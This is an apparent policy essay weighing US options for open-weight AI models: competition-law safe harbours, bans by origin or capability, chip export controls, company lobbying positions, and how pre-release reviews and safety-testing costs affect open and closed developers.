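Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting American laboratories from competition law if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The laboratories want this "safe harbour" so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. The schedule would let companies that build on open models plan around American releases instead of turning to Qwen or DeepSeek.

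The commitment to a schedule conflicts with the evaluations. If evaluators can stop a dangerous release, customers cannot rely on the date. If a laboratory loses its legal protection by missing the date, it has a strong reason to pass the tests, and the evaluators will be under pressure to let it.

The bargain's value also depends on the delay before publication. In early December the best US open-weight model was about six months behind closed ones, so a closed model published a year after its launch would probably be weaker than the best open-weight model already available. One published after three months would be useful, but three more months of exclusive sales would be worth $1.5 billion to its developer, using the earlier illustration of a lead worth $500 million a month. Legal protection for sharing information about threats would have to be very valuable to make up for losing those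 sales.

The exemption could also harm competition, because the companies that would receive it already dominate the market for closed models. They have good reasons to share details of an attack or a distillation campaign, but they could also use the meetings to agree on whom to refuse access. Limiting the exemption to security information would avoid much of this risk, and the government could grant it without requiring anyone to publish weights.

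### A ban

Calls for a ban cover two different policies. By July the debate in Washington had moved towards banning open-weight models by country of origin, or requiring labels stating a model's origin. Both measures are aimed mostly at China. The other policy is to ban the release of any model above a certain level of dangerous ability, whoever made it.

A national ban on Chinese models could protect government agencies and other sensitive users from censored answers or possible backdoors. It would do little to prevent misuse, because criminals would keep their copies and could download new ones abroad. Law-abiding American companies would lose models that handle most of their tokens on OpenRouter, and some would switch to more expensive American closed models. Security concerns therefore support a limited rule on government purchases much more strongly than a national ban.

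Banning dangerous releases, whoever the developer is, addresses the right problem. The best objection is that one country cannot make the ban work alone. AKE, a risk consultancy, warns that restricting open-weight releases could push developers toward Chinese models with fewer checks. If the United States stopped its own companies from releasing dangerous models and China did not, attackers would still get similar models some months later, and American users would depend more on Chinese developers.

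An agreement between the two countries would answer much of this objection, since they produce most of the strongest models. Such an agreement is possible. In September they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the Chinese draft already treats malicious code as too dangerous to export. But each country would need a way to check that the other was complying. Limits on open releases would be easier to verify than limits on secret training, because an open release is easy to see.

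### Control of chips

Chips are physical, expensive and made by few companies, so a government can track them more easily than model files. Limits on chips can slow the training of the next model even after the current one is public. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had about 5% of America's computing capacity and was two years behind as a result, according to Cheung and Wang. He needs chips and money, so he had reason to stress the shortage. Open-weight models trail closed ones by less than two years on benchmarks, which suggests that computing capacity is not the only factor in their performance.

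US officials also considered tying export licences to how much computing power a buyer wanted. Researchers at Fudan University describe a leaked plan whose lowest tier covered purchases of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. The government withdrew the plan before formally issuing it.

Such a rule would do little to stop someone who only wants to run a published model. Kimi K3's weights fit on eight large data-centre chips, so a buyer just below that limit could run more than 120 copies, which could be enough for a criminal group or a small state. Chip controls work much better against training a frontier model, which takes far more hardware, than against misuse of an existing one.

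Export controls on chips may also strengthen the system they are meant to weaken. An article in Lawfare argues that scarcity makes Chinese companies more dependent on state resources, and so more willing to follow the government's priorities. Open release also helps Chinese chip makers, who can adapt their products to any model whose weights are public. Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Controls can still slow an opponent down despite bad side effects, and whether they are worthwhile depends on how long the delay lasts and how the United States uses it.

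### What the companies ask for

Anthropic asks for more regulation than any other large American developer. It endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it supports mandatory safety tests, export controls on chips and a lawful government power to block unsafe releases. These positions are consistent with its stated worries about dangerous models, but tests that block open competitors would also protect its revenue.

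In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that the federal government override state AI laws and offer companies a voluntary partnership. It also proposed that allied countries ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. It has since signed the July letter against premature limits on open weights, while its president has warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills. These positions can be consistent if OpenAI wants to protect American open models and restrict Chinese ones. They would also suit OpenAI's commercial interests, since it sells closed models and occasionally publishes an open one.

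Nvidia opposes limits on both models and chips, and it would lose sales under almost any form of hardware control. In August 2025 it published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", which rejected proposals to build remote off switches into its processors and argued that such a switch would be a security flaw that attackers could exploit. This is a serious technical objection, although a system that only reported a chip's rough location would be less dangerous than one that could turn it off.

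Meta used to be the leading American supporter of open weights but has become more selective. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In the same month Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. According to Tse and colleagues, Meta acknowledges in its own safety framework that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. Its decision in October to keep its best model closed is consistent with that concern, but also gives it a product to sell.

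Z.ai's developers helped write a framework with stricter pre-release standards for open-weight models than for closed ones. It leaves the release decision to the developer, which is probably what matters most to Z.ai commercially. None of these companies is asking for a rule that would clearly burden it more than its competitors.

### Do rules for closed models alone encourage open release?

The White House review excludes open-weight models, so a developer can avoid it by publishing its weights. This could in principle encourage the open release of models with dangerous abilities, but a company that makes its money by selling access would lose more from publishing than from a delay. In the earlier illustration, a 30-day delay costs a closed developer about $500 million. Publishing the model would give up its whole lead, worth $1.5 billion if an open-weight model would otherwise have taken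 three months to catch up. The review is also voluntary, so declining it is cheaper than accepting the delay or publishing the model.

Companies that make their money elsewhere, such as Meta and Nvidia, have a stronger incentive to publish their models. They give up less by doing so, and might value an earlier launch more than some extra API revenue. Even for them, the review is only one consideration. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) contrasts these two companies with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta's newest frontier model is closed and would presumably be reviewed too.

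Delaying closed models can help open ones even if no developer changes its release strategy. Claude Fable 5.1 led for 64 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it. If a review had held Fable back by 30 days and Moonshot had still released Kimi on the same date, the lead would have fallen to 34 days. The effect would be smaller if Moonshot needed Claude's outputs, because the review would then have delayed Moonshot too. The real delay may also be shorter than 30 days, because a closed developer can run its own tests during the review.

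Government reviews could push customers toward closed models. Fortune reports that open-weight companies worry buyers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, and that open developers do not know whether they could submit their own models for review. A bank choosing a model would probably find an official review reassuring, even if it knew little about what the review covered.

There is little reason to think the current rules will make closed developers publish the weights of dangerous models. The bigger problem is that a developer that already intends to publish them faces no federal check before release, the only point at which a check could stop it. This is hard to justify on security grounds, because that developer can't correct a mistake later, as a closed model's developer can.

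### Would equal rules favour large closed companies?

Safety rules could burden open-weight developers more than closed ones, because much of the cost of testing and paperwork does not depend on a company's size. If a full set of safety tests and an audit cost $5 million, that would be 0.25% of the cost of a closed model that took $2 billion to develop, but 2.5% of the cost of an open-weight model that took $200 million. The closed developer can also pass some of the expense on to customers, while the open-weight developer has no way to charge most of its users.

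Still, 2.5% would not stop many companies from building a frontier model. A long or unpredictable wait for approval would hurt them more, especially start-ups that need a successful release to raise money. A university that fine-tunes a small model could not afford even a fraction of $5 million, but a sensible threshold would exempt it. The government could also pay for the tests, and CAISI's work on Chinese models shows that the agency can run tests without the developer's help.

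The effect of applying equal rules to open and closed models depends on what the rules require. Most frontier developers could afford to run the same tests on every model with dangerous abilities, but open-weight developers could not provide the same safeguards after release. A law that required continuous monitoring of all models would therefore effectively ban open weights, even if lawmakers did not intend it to.

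The same test results should sometimes lead to different decisions for open-weight and closed models. If a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, its developer might reasonably offer it to vetted scientists through a closed service, but should not publish the weights, because their release is irreversible. Some open-weight developers would lose business under this rule. A government could limit the damage to competition by applying the rule only to abilities with evidence of serious harm and by publishing the reasons for each refusal.
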